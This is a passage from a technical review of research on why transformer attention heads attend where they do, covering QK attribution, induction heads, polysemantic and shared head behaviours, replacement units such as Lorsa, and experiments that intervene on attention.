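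This is consistent with the finding that average attention predicts almost nothing, because averaging counts useful and useless heads equally. It also supports much of Bastings and Filippova's argument, since attention became a good guide to importance only after deletions had shown which heads to trust. The coefficients apply to only one model, so using the method on another requires a new round of deletions. Getting the weights may also take extra computation, since fast software often has to recompute them. For a single prediction by a small classifier, a gradient is still the simpler choice.

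## Why does a head attend to one token rather than another?

Most maps of influence take the attention weights as given and trace what passed through them. They can show that a model used a particular token, but not why a head gave that token a large weight. To explain the weight, researchers must identify which properties of the two tokens produced the attention score. Since 2021 they have developed several ways to do this, all of which rely on splitting a dot product exactly into a sum.

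### Where a head attends and what it copies

In terms of the residual stream, the score between a querying position $i$ and another position $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K.$$

This expression is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each vector when the other is fixed. If $x_j$ is the sum of two parts, its score is the sum of the parts' separate scores, and the same is true of $x_i$. A head's scores also depend on only a small part of each vector. In the original transformer, $W_{QK}$ is a 512 × 512 matrix, but its rank is at most 64 because queries and keys have 64 entries. At least 448 independent directions in the key-side vector therefore have no effect on that head's scores.

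The head uses its other two matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, to compute its output, $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$, which it adds to the residual stream at position $i$. Elhage and colleagues use the term "QK circuit" for the part of the head that computes the scores and "OV circuit" for the part that contains $W_O W_V$. The QK circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines what it copies from there.

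To show that the QK and OV circuits can be studied separately, Elhage and colleagues describe running a model twice. The first run records every attention pattern, and the second keeps those patterns frozen. In an attention-only model, the next-token scores are then a linear function of the input tokens, if one ignores the rescaling of vectors between layers. Many attribution methods freeze the patterns for this reason, so they leave out everything the QK circuits did.

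In a model with a single attention layer and no feed-forward layers, one can read both circuits as tables with an entry for each pair of tokens, or some 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of about 50,000. The QK table gives the score between any two tokens, and the OV table shows which next tokens become more likely when the head attends to a given token. These tables can explain odd mistakes. Suppose one head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The OV circuit's output depends only on "keep", so it raises the probability of both words in both cases, and the head also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

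### Induction heads

With two or more layers, one head can change what another head attends to. The best-known example is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has already appeared in the text. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a circuit of two heads in different layers:

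1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about that token. The vector at "sat" now contains the information that the previous token was "cat".
2. The induction head's query at the second "cat" matches keys that contain "the previous token was 'cat'". The first "sat" has such a key, so the head attends to it, and its OV circuit raises the probability of "sat" as the next token.

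Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the first head's output becomes part of the second head's keys. A one-layer model can't do it. If the current token has not appeared before, the induction head attends to the first token in the text and adds almost nothing, as heads with an attention sink do.

An induction head attends from "cat" to "sat" because it matches "cat" with an earlier "cat" that was followed by "sat", and it would do the same with any two words. In an attention grid, the large weight from "cat" to "sat" could be mistaken for a link between a subject and its verb. Olsson and colleagues therefore identify induction heads with repeated sequences of random tokens, where grammar and familiar phrases can't help. They count a head as an induction head if it attends from a token to whatever followed that token last time and makes that continuation more likely.

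"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports that induction heads form in a narrow window early in training, at the same time as models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The paper suggests that these heads may account for most of that ability. It presents strong evidence from removing heads in small attention-only models, but describes its evidence for large models as mostly correlational.

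### The score as a sum of matches

The vectors in a large model contain far more than the identity of the previous token. To find out what is in them, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few features out of a large dictionary. A feature is a direction in the model's internal vectors, and researchers label it by looking at the texts where it is active. The two vectors become

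$$x_i = \sum_f a_f d_f + b + e_i, \qquad x_j = \sum_g c_g d_g + b + e_j.$$

Here $d_f$ is the direction of feature $f$, and $a_f$ and $c_g$ are the strengths of the features at the two positions. The vector $b$ is a constant bias, and $e_i$ and $e_j$ are errors, the parts that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. Putting both sums into the formula for the score and multiplying out gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\left(\sum_f \sum_g a_f c_g\, d_f^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_g\right) + \text{terms with a bias or an error}.$$

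Each term in the double sum is one match between a query-side feature and a key-side feature. Kamath and colleagues call this expansion QK attribution. If the model rescales its vectors before computing queries and keys, the features must first be adjusted to account for this. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) derives the same expansion and notes that the factor $d_f^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_g$ depends only on the model's weights. Before running the model on any text, one can therefore use this factor to see which features a head could match.

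*Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* explains that finding features in the queries and keys separately does not show which keys matter to which queries.

For example, Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text about "Aunt Mary Sue" that breaks off after another "Aunt Mary", and the model continued with "Sue". They found two separate matches in the heads responsible. The query's "Mary" features matched key features for "the token after 'Mary'", and the query's features for an aunt's or uncle's name matched the same kind of features in the key. The cross terms between the two kinds of feature were weak.

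Suppose that the text also mentions a neighbour called Mary Smith, and that the scores from the last "Mary" are made up as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Query side | Key side | "Sue" | "Smith" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | Token after "Mary" | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Aunt's or uncle's name | Aunt's or uncle's name | 2.0 | 0 |
| Aunt's or uncle's name | Token after "Mary" | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bias terms | Bias terms | 0.5 | 0.5 |
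| Score | | 5.6 | 3.6 |

The scores differ by 2.0, so the weight on "Sue" is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the weight on "Smith". The largest term, 3.0, is the same for both names, so it doesn't explain this difference, but it helps explain why the head attends to either name rather than to the other words in the text. The explanation for a weight therefore depends on which other token it is compared with.

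### Case studies in Claude 3.5 Haiku

QK attribution explains one head's score for one pair of tokens, but a large model has many heads, and most contribute little to a given answer. Kamath and colleagues therefore first measure how much each head contributes to the connection between a feature at one position and a next-layer feature at another position. They multiply the head's attention weight by how strongly its OV circuit turns the first feature into the second. Then they examine the scores of the heads with large contributions.

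In the "Aunt Sally" text, the heads that mark "Sally" as an aunt's name attend from "Sally" to "Aunt" because query-side features for first names match key-side features for a title before a name, which are also active on words like "Mr.". When "Aunt" appears again, the heads that attend back to "Sally" combine a tendency to attend to names in general with a tendency to attend to the names of aunts and uncles.

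To test this, the researchers reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" in roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, but only inside the QK circuit, so the information the heads copied from "Sally" stayed the same. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names instead. They had to change so many heads partly because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they got the same effect with fewer than half as many changes.

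Similar heads can match sounds. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined a head in the same model that attends from "gleam", at the end of a line of verse, to the line break after "dream". The main match is between a query feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line and a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copies the line break, as in an ordinary induction head. Only the QK circuit differs, because it matches a sound rather than a particular token.

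The researchers asked Claude when the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. For the heads that attended to the correct option, QK attribution showed that a query feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question matched a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B. The query-side bias also matched that feature, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers even outside multiple-choice questions.

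Kamath and colleagues then suppressed the "correct answer" feature on option B and added it to A or C, which changed the model's answer. This is good evidence that the feature directs the heads' attention. The experiment doesn't explain how the model worked out that 1945 was correct, and large error terms hindered the attempt to trace that further back.

Given the French prompt "Le contraire de 'petit' est" ("the opposite of 'small' is"), the model predicts "grand". When the researchers suppressed "opposite" features on the query side of the relevant heads, it instead predicted words close in meaning to "petit", such as "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a comparable case in a model trained to use less attention, where a few heads turn "large" into "small".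 The features behind one head's query respond to quantities, comparisons and contrast.

The model answers "Yes" to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" if the colour is red. Kamath and colleagues found that two groups of heads connect the colour word to "banana". In what they call concordance heads, the match between "yellow" on the query side and "banana" on the key side raises the attention score, and the match between "red" and "banana" lowers it. In discordance heads, the signs are reversed. When a concordance head attends to "banana", its OV circuit adds a feature for plausible properties, while a discordance head adds one for statements that clash. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out a banana's colour first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that.

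In the "yellow" prompt, reducing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one on the query side of these heads made the concordance heads attend less to "banana" and the discordance heads attend more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of even one head could change the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" took a larger change to the concordance heads than turning "Yes" into "No" took to the discordance heads. One possible reason is that the model accepts a statement only after several checks succeed but rejects it after a single clash.

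The same concordance heads distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". At "23", a query feature for numbers five apart matches the "5" and raises the heads' scores. Here too, the researchers found no clear sign that the model first computes the sum and then compares it with 23.

These experiments come much closer to establishing a mechanism than a grid of weights does. The researchers identify the properties behind a score, change them, and find that both the attention and the answer move as predicted. The experiments also show that a weight reveals little by itself, since a large weight from a colour to "banana" can mean that the two match in one head and that they clash in another. But the researchers chose only a handful of prompts, and they don't expect a head to have only the role they found on one prompt.

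### Errors, position and competition

QK attribution accounts for the whole attention score only if it includes the error terms, which have no description. An error on the query or key side also multiplies with every feature on the other side. If the terms that involve errors are large, the list of named matches may miss the main reason for the score.

Another gap is the effect of position. In models with rotary encoding, the same two features can match strongly at one distance and weakly at another. Kamath and colleagues say their method extends to such models, but they left position out of their induction example. Position probably matters there, because if a text names several aunts, the model might favour the most recent one. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, found that when a token has occurred several times before, the induction heads of one Qwen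 model attend to different successors of that token, depending on the head and the context.

The third gap is competition between tokens. Researchers can compute QK attributions for every token a head might have attended to, including the matches that lowered a score, but in 2025 they still had to compare the lists by hand. In 2026, Luger and colleagues studied only one pair of tokens at a time. They note that a head could follow the rule "attend to A if present, otherwise B" just by scoring A higher than B, and that their analysis would miss this.

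Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, offer an automatic way to take competition into account. Their method, ACC++, doesn't need a sparse autoencoder. It splits the head's matrix into pairs of directions by singular value decomposition, so that (leaving out the scaling)

$$x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (x_i^{\top} u_k)(v_k^{\top} x_j).$$

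Each query-side direction $u_k$ interacts with only one key-side direction, $v_k$, and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of their interaction. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) compares each pair to a key and a lock because the pair adds to the attention score only when both tokens activate it.

Because the residual stream is a sum, ACC++ can treat each earlier component's contribution in each direction as a separate candidate cause. It estimates how much each candidate changed the attention weight after the softmax, then removes the most influential ones until the weight falls below a threshold. In the example with "Sue" and "Smith", removing "Mary" from the query would lower both scores by 3.0 and leave the ratio of the two weights unchanged. Removing the query's "aunt's or uncle's name" feature would lower both scores to 3.5, so the preference for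 "Sue" would disappear.

An earlier version of the method scored candidates without the softmax and found far more apparent causes. On sentences like the one in which John gives Mary a drink, it traced an average of 7,086 connections in Google's Gemma-2 2B, compared with 215 for ACC++. In GPT-2 Small, the average fell from 639 to 154. Both sets of causes explain the same attention by the researchers' test, so most of the extra connections were probably unnecessary. ACC++ also handles rotary encoding by rotating the token vectors before applying a single matrix per head. This makes the score exact, but doesn't by itself separate the effect of position from that of content.

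The directions come from the mathematics of the matrix and need not mean anything to people. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each cause from texts where the cause was strong, then had a judge model check whether the description fitted such texts better than random ones. By this test, 63% of the causes were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The test is lenient, as they acknowledge, since it only distinguishes a description from noise. The largest model had the lowest share, which is a little discouraging.

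### Matched and mismatched pairs

Another approach is to begin with a property that might matter and find out where a head's queries and keys represent it. Lee and colleagues do this by comparing pairs of tokens that match on the property with pairs that don't. For each query $q$, they take one key $k^+$ that has the same value of the property and another key $k^-$ that has a different one, while keeping everything else about the two keys the same. They then average the products of queries and keys over many examples and subtract:

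$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^+)^{\top}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^-)^{\top}\big].$$

$\Delta C$ is called the contrastive covariance. Each product $q k^{\top}$ is a table of every query entry multiplied by every key entry.

Take queries and keys with only two entries, where the first entry encodes colour and the second encodes size, each as 1 or −1. If the colours match, the product of the two colour entries is always 1, and if they differ it is always −1. The product of the size entries has the same average in both cases because the two keys have the same size. Colour and size are independent, so the mixed products average to zero. Subtracting leaves

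$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which isolates colour. In a real head, the property can lie in any direction, and it can take up several dimensions. The singular vectors of $\Delta C$ then give its directions in the queries and in the keys. The number of large singular values gives its rank, which is the number of dimensions it takes up.

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on single attention heads trained on an artificial task. Each head receives 16 items and has to retrieve the label of the item that matches a query on two hidden properties. They chose the number of dimensions (the rank) of each property, so they knew the right answer. With 8- or 16-entry keys, the method recovered both ranks as long as the two properties together needed fewer dimensions than the keys had.

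They also swapped the parts of two keys that encoded the properties. Swapping both properties moved all of the attention from the correct item to the other one. Swapping random directions had much less effect, except when the two properties took up nearly the whole key, because any swap of that size replaces almost all of the key.

When the two properties together needed more dimensions than the keys had, the head stored them in overlapping directions (superposition), and the method recovered the wrong ranks. Nobody knows how often this happens in real language models. Even when the keys had enough dimensions, the head sometimes split a property into independent parts, so what the researchers considered one feature did not match the units the model used.

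They then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. Some heads in these models pick out the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits. In Llama, each of five categories took up a single dimension. Swapping these five dimensions between two items moved attention from, say, a fruit to an animal much more effectively than swapping five random dimensions. But some attention stayed where it was, so the heads must also use properties that the method did not find.

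The other test used texts that place nine objects in lettered boxes and then ask which box holds, for example, the jam. A head could find the box by its order in the list ("the second one") or by the object's identity. Lee and colleagues found both. Order usually took up two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten. Swapping either moved some of the attention to another box, and swapping both moved most of it.

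The researchers also measured how much of the score these two properties explain. They split each query into a part for order, a part for identity and a remainder, then multiplied each part by the keys. The three results add up exactly to the score. Because the order part is taken out first, any overlap between order and identity counts as order. In the sentence they show, the head relied more on identity than on order, and both properties gave some support to wrong boxes, which could easily be missed by looking only at the final weights. A visible part of the score remained unexplained.

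They give no average for the unexplained part across texts. Its size would also be hard to interpret, because an unexplained amount that is the same for every box doesn't affect the weights. It would be more useful to know how much the unexplained part varies from box to box.

The contrastive method avoids autoencoder errors and needs no training, but researchers have to know in advance which property to test. QK attribution can reveal unexpected matches, such as the one between colours and "banana".

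### Rules that hold across texts

All of these explanations start from particular texts or a chosen property. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tried instead to extract general rules from the heads of GPT-2 Small. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each head's output and looked for pairs of input features that activate an output feature. In one first-layer head, for example, an output feature activates when "then" follows an earlier "If". The query feature for "then" matches the key feature for "If", and the value at "If" promotes the output feature.

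For each output feature, they considered 100 key features and up to 100 query features for each, then ranked these pairs, up to 10,000 in total, by their influence. They tested whether the top pairs could predict when the output feature would be active, using texts where it was very active and texts where it was inactive. For most features, about 100 pairs predicted this well, though they worked better in early layers than in later ones. The test leaves out texts where a feature is only weakly active, which are probably harder to predict.

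Some features also depend on which tokens are absent. One becomes active at "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address, unless "twitter" also appears. When it does, the head attends to "twitter", which takes attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. This is easy to miss when looking only at texts where the feature is active, since they don't contain "twitter". The researchers checked such cases in the first layer by adding a distracting word to the start of a text, and the output feature became weaker with each copy they added. Their estimates of the share of features with such distractors range from over a quarter to a majority.

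Other rules depend on counts. One feature tends to be more active when "games" has appeared several times, so no single pair of tokens explains its activity.

The attention score adds up all the matches between query and key features, and some may be negative. Friedman and colleagues nevertheless assume that one query feature and one key feature are enough to trigger a rule, whatever else is active at the two tokens. "If" and "then" might match strongly while the features for their positions lower the score because the words are far apart. Whether the head attends to "If" depends on the total score, so a rule that mentions only the two words will sometimes be wrong. A list of every combination would be accurate but too long to be useful. Friedman and colleagues also assume that the head copies the same feature that attracted its attention, which isn't always true. For example, a head could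 attend to the previous token because of its position and copy the information that it is an adjective.

Features may be the wrong units for writing rules about attention. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divide the model's weight matrices instead of its internal vectors. They train the pieces so that each text needs only a few of them and the model still works when any combination of the others is removed. Each attention score is then a sum of interactions between pieces of the query matrix and pieces of the key matrix. In a small four-layer model, one query piece that is active on verbs such as "is" interacts with two key pieces. Together with the first key piece, it detects "it" followed by such a verb. The second key piece has a largely overlapping role. Such query and key pieces usually span several heads.

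## Does one attention head correspond to one relation?

Researchers usually name an attention head after what it does on a chosen set of sentences. A head that links objects to their verbs in newspaper text becomes the "direct object head", and one that finds the right option in a quiz, the "answer selection head". Such a name suggests that the head does the same thing on other texts, that it does little else, and that no other head in the model does this job. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* argues that this habit has produced a crude catalogue of head types, which hides how different heads are related.

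The usual test for grammar can't show that a head corresponds to only one relation, because it starts from pairs of words with a known relation rather than from the head's large weights. Suppose a text contains 50 direct objects and a head finds the verb for 43 of them, an accuracy of 86%. If the head also has 200 large weights between other kinds of tokens, direct objects account for only 18% of its large weights.

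### One head with several behaviours

Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, a tool that shows what a head does on a broad sample of ordinary text. It displays examples where the head attends strongly, lists the tokens it links most, and uses QK attribution to split individual scores into matches between features. They applied it to heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including some that earlier work had studied on one narrow task.

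One of these was an early head that helps the model measure the width of a line. It attends from each line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, the head also does two unrelated things. The tokenizer splits the years from 1000 to 1999 in two, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". It also often attends from one piece of a long word to an earlier piece, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". Most of the examples the researchers saw fitted one of these three behaviours.

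Tokens that look different to people can still produce similar queries and keys, so what look like three behaviours might be one. To check, the researchers plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along the few directions in which they vary most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots. The researchers acknowledge that this is only suggestive, because the directions with the most variation may not be the ones that affect the attention score. But together with the examples, it made them fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, meaning it has several unrelated behaviours.

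Even the description of one behaviour turned out to be slightly wrong. The examples and the feature matches both suggested that the head links the two parts of any year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers put different years into a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986.

Other studies have found similar heads. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), He, Wang and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", also copy words and help to form acronyms. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) describes "general-purpose" heads that serve different relations in different translation directions.

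*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* points out that removing a polysemantic head disrupts all its functions at once, which makes removal experiments harder to interpret.

### A head with one general job

Kamath and colleagues had found that the answer selection head attends to the correct option in multiple-choice questions. But none of the ordinary texts where it attended most strongly contained a multiple-choice question. The plots that had separated the line-width head's behaviours showed a single cloud of points for this head.

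QK attribution was more helpful. The scores had a similar structure in a multiple-choice question, a piece of code that classifies sentiment, and a dialogue between two speakers. Features on the key side marked some earlier content as relevant, and features on the query side indicated that the model was about to produce content of that kind. The OV circuit then copied the content the head attended to. However, each text involved different features, so the head might have one general behaviour or many narrow ones that look alike.

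To decide between these, Luger and colleagues multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix and checked which other features ended up close to it. Most were features for other kinds of relevant content. These features are nearly at right angles to the "correct answer" feature in the residual stream, so the key matrix removes most of the difference between them. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features closest to a feature for years were all about years.

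The researchers' best guess is that the head has a single function: it helps the model repeat earlier content by identifying what the model is about to mention. If so, "answer selection" is an accurate name but too narrow. They are not fully convinced, because they checked only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on every text. "Relevant content" is also so broad that it could fit almost anything a head copies.

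### A head that attends to what doesn't belong

In a third head, the tokens with the most attention were mainly places, along with some people and teams. The head did not reliably link teams to their players. In one text, it attended to "Kidd" from "Knicks" and not from "Nets", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known as a Net. In sentences the researchers wrote, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did. From "Europe", it attended to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe.

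They then generated 185 sentences that each list five cities and say all of them are in a certain country, though one is not. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. Picking a city at random would find the foreign one 20% of the time.

To see how the head does this, the researchers computed its query for each country and its key for each city, and subtracted the average query and the average key. They measured the cosine of the angle between each query and each key, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The average was −0.47 for a country and its own cities, and 0.01 for a country and cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, the average cosine between countries and their own cities is 0.17, so the head's matrices reverse the similarity. The foreign city thus seems to get the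 largest share of attention after the softmax mainly because the other four cities match the country badly.

In this head, a large weight between a country and a city usually means that the city is not in that country. Someone who saw the weight in a grid would probably conclude that it is, which is a serious problem for the relation claim.

The words at the two positions can also mislead. In a text about a trip to Zambia, this head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. In the QK attribution, the largest contribution came from a match between an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambia feature in the key. The Zambia feature was there because an earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written information about Zambia at the position of "a".

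When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, it was 0.10. The median for the 51 other African countries they tried was 0.27, so Ivory Coast was unusual, and most of the drop would have occurred with a typical African country. Still, the median weight was about three times the weight with Zambia, which fits the idea that the head attends less between things that belong together.

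Despite the 98% result, many examples did not clearly fit the name "odd-one-out head" when Luger and colleagues returned to ordinary texts. Some weren't about places, and in others the head linked places that were all in the same region. The researchers believe they have found only part of what the head does with places. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced a public version that covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, so other researchers can now look for similar exceptions in open models.

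### One behaviour across several heads

The correspondence can also fail when several heads share one behaviour, so that each head's attention pattern shows only part of it. Luger and colleagues suspected that this happens but knew of no confirmed example in a real language model. They were looking for a behaviour that is hard to understand from any single head but clear from several heads viewed together. Heads that cooperate but each make sense alone, such as those that help the model decide where to break a line, don't count.

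There was already statistical evidence. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, an informal update from Anthropic, trained what they call multi-token transcoders. A multi-token transcoder imitates an attention layer with a large set of features, each of which detects something at one position and writes one direction at another. To move a feature $f$ between positions, it uses a mixture of the patterns of the model's own heads:

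$$\alpha^{(f)}_{ij} = \sum_h c_{fh}\, \alpha^{h}_{ij},$$

where $\alpha^{h}_{ij}$ is head $h$'s attention weight and $c_{fh}$ is a learned number that determines how much the feature relies on that head. If each behaviour belonged to one head, allowing only one head per feature should do little harm. In fact, the restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features to imitate the layer equally well. Its features also linked seemingly unrelated tokens much more often.

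Jermyn and colleagues consider this moderate evidence that heads share behaviours. But a mixture of heads has more freedom than a single head, so it might fit better even if no behaviour depended on several heads.

More direct evidence came from Bushnaq and colleagues, who split a small model's weight matrices into simple pieces and announced their paper on 5 May 2026 (LessWrong (Curated & Popular), 2026). In the model's second layer, one head gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, so the usual methods would identify it as the previous-token head. But other heads in the layer also attend to the previous token a good deal.

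The researchers traced this attention to one piece of the query matrix, active on 96.7% of tokens, and one piece of the key matrix, active on 99.8%. In most of the layer's heads, the interaction between the two raises the scores of nearby tokens and has a weak or negative effect on distant ones. When the researchers removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query piece made no visible difference.

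The heads seem to copy largely different information from those recent tokens. If so, the layer may use several heads because together they can collect more information than one could. Bushnaq and colleagues call their evidence for this weak.

The same query piece also interacts with a key piece that is active on punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This interaction makes heads attend to earlier boundaries in the text. One head attends to boundaries many tokens back, two to boundaries a few tokens back, and another only to very recent ones. The previous-token head also contributes to this behaviour. So in this layer, a head has several behaviours and shares each of them with other heads.

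These results only partly provide the example that Luger and colleagues wanted. The removal experiment shows that attention to recent tokens has a common source in several heads, not just that the heads have similar patterns. But a single head's pattern is enough to show that it attends to recent tokens, so the case would probably fail Luger and colleagues' standard for the same reason as the line-breaking heads. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid calling what they found "attention head superposition". They reserve that term for layers that spread more computations over a set of heads than there are heads in the set.

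Their method may also make behaviours look more widely shared than they are. Each query piece responds to one direction in the residual stream and can contribute to the queries of every head in the layer. If several heads respond to the same direction, a single piece can represent them all, even if each head would work equally well without the others. The pieces are also not completely reliable. The model still predicts fairly well after a 20-step search for the most harmful combination of supposedly unneeded pieces to remove, but its predictions break down when the search takes 160 steps.

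### Replacing heads with smaller units

Heads may be the wrong units, and multi-token transcoders are one attempt to find better ones. Jermyn and colleagues trained them with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model and found many features with clear roles. One feature attends to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. But because these features reuse the attention patterns of the original heads, they can't explain why the model attends where it does. The team had also tried to train a complete replacement for an attention layer, with new queries and keys, but could not get it to work well.

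He and colleagues had more success with such a replacement, which they call low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. It consists of thousands of small heads trained together to reproduce the output of one attention layer. Each head writes in only one direction, and only a few are active at each token. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, about 6,000 of them replace the 12 heads in each layer, with 64 active per token. In Llama 3.1-8B, about 32,000 replace the 32 heads in each layer, with 128 active per token.

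Many of the small heads have narrow roles. When Llama is given "36+62=", three of them respond to the first number. One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, another for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Three others identify 62 in the same way.

He and colleagues also calculated how many of Pythia's original heads it takes to account for at least 90% of each small head's output. About half of the small heads came mainly from one original head, a quarter from two, an eighth from three, and the rest from more than three. (According to the paper's main text, about 25% extend over several heads, but this more detailed breakdown implies half.) For example, one small head makes "you" more likely after a word that "you" followed earlier in the text. Its output comes almost equally from two original heads, but both are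 induction heads, so one could recognise this behaviour too in either head alone.

In tests of its design, Lorsa left 11% to 12% of the variation in the original layer's output unexplained. Its small heads are also not fully independent, because they share queries and keys in groups of 64 in Pythia and 128 in Llama. When He and colleagues gave each small head its own much shorter queries and keys instead, Lorsa copied the original layer considerably less well. A small head's output can therefore be simple even when the reason it attends to a particular token is complicated. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* addresses this by listing the pairs of query and key features that contribute most to a small head's attention in Qwen3-1.7B.

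Luger and colleagues raise another objection to both Lorsa and multi-token transcoders. If every unit can write only one direction, a general behaviour such as copying has to be divided among many units. The small heads in Pythia include separate ones for continuing last names, abbreviations and the word piece "ve", though the model may have a single mechanism for all of them. A head that does one general job, as the answer selection head may, would be split into many units. Luger and colleagues would like someone to split a simple case, like the line-width head, into three heads with one behaviour each and check that these together reproduce the original's output.

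### Training a model to use fewer links

Another option is to change the model so that its attention is easier to follow. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* does this by adding a gate to every link between two tokens in every head. The gate $A_{ij}$ is either 0 or 1, and the head's weighted sum becomes

$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, \alpha_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad P(A_{ij} = 1) = \sigma(q_i^{\top} k_j),$$

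where $\sigma$ turns the product of query and key into a probability. Further training then closes as many gates as possible while keeping the model's prediction loss below a set limit.

The gate depends on the product itself, not on how it compares with the products for other tokens, so a link tends to stay open only if the key fits the query well. An ordinary attention weight shows only how well the key fits relative to other keys. Because the gate acts after the softmax, a head can also take nothing from any token without an attention sink.

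The method removed more than 99.5% of links in both models tested:

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Links kept | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss after | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Resulting rise in perplexity | about 2% | about 4% |

The final losses were within 0.01 of the targets, so performance fell slightly. The GPT-2 experiments used texts of only 64 tokens, so 0.22% is fewer than ten links per head.

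With so few links, it takes fewer heads to explain a given behaviour. In one test, GPT-2 had to repeat a sequence of letters. To account for 90% of its preference for the right letter, the researchers needed 61 heads in the original model and 9 in the sparse one, and most of those 9 had the clean pattern of an induction head. Across all tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. In a tiny model trained to add two-digit numbers, the sparse version attends to the digits it has to add and then to the carried digit if there is one, while the ordinary version spreads its attention over nearly everything.

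These simpler patterns describe the retrained model, and the original may work differently. When Voita and colleagues pruned heads from translation models, for example, some of the remaining heads took on new functions. The researchers who retrained the model also counted heads and links, not the behaviours of each head, so a head in the sparse model could still do several unrelated things on different texts.

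## Does changing attention change what a language model does?

An attention pattern shows which positions a head draws from, but not whether the model's output would change if the head drew from others. The output might stay the same because the same information is available elsewhere in the text, or because later layers don't use what the head adds. To find out whether a model relies on a pattern, researchers change the attention and see whether the output changes. In 2019, some researchers did this by erasing attention weights in text classifiers with a single attention layer. A language model has hundreds of heads in dozens of layers, so researchers have more weights to choose from, and there are more paths by which information can bypass the change.

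### What each intervention changes

| Intervention | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a link | One position can't read directly from another in the chosen layers | Indirect routes between the two positions |
| Removing a head | Everything the head adds to the residual stream | The other heads, until they react |
| Substituting a pattern | Where the head attends | The values at each position |
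| Adding weight | The shares of the chosen tokens, and so of all others | The values at each position |

Researchers block a link between two tokens by setting its score to minus infinity before the softmax. The remaining weights then grow, as *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes, so the output may change even if the blocked token didn't matter. Blocking a control link as well helps to check for this. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) blocks attention from an identity to the cultural item associated with it and, as a control, from a different identity to the same item.

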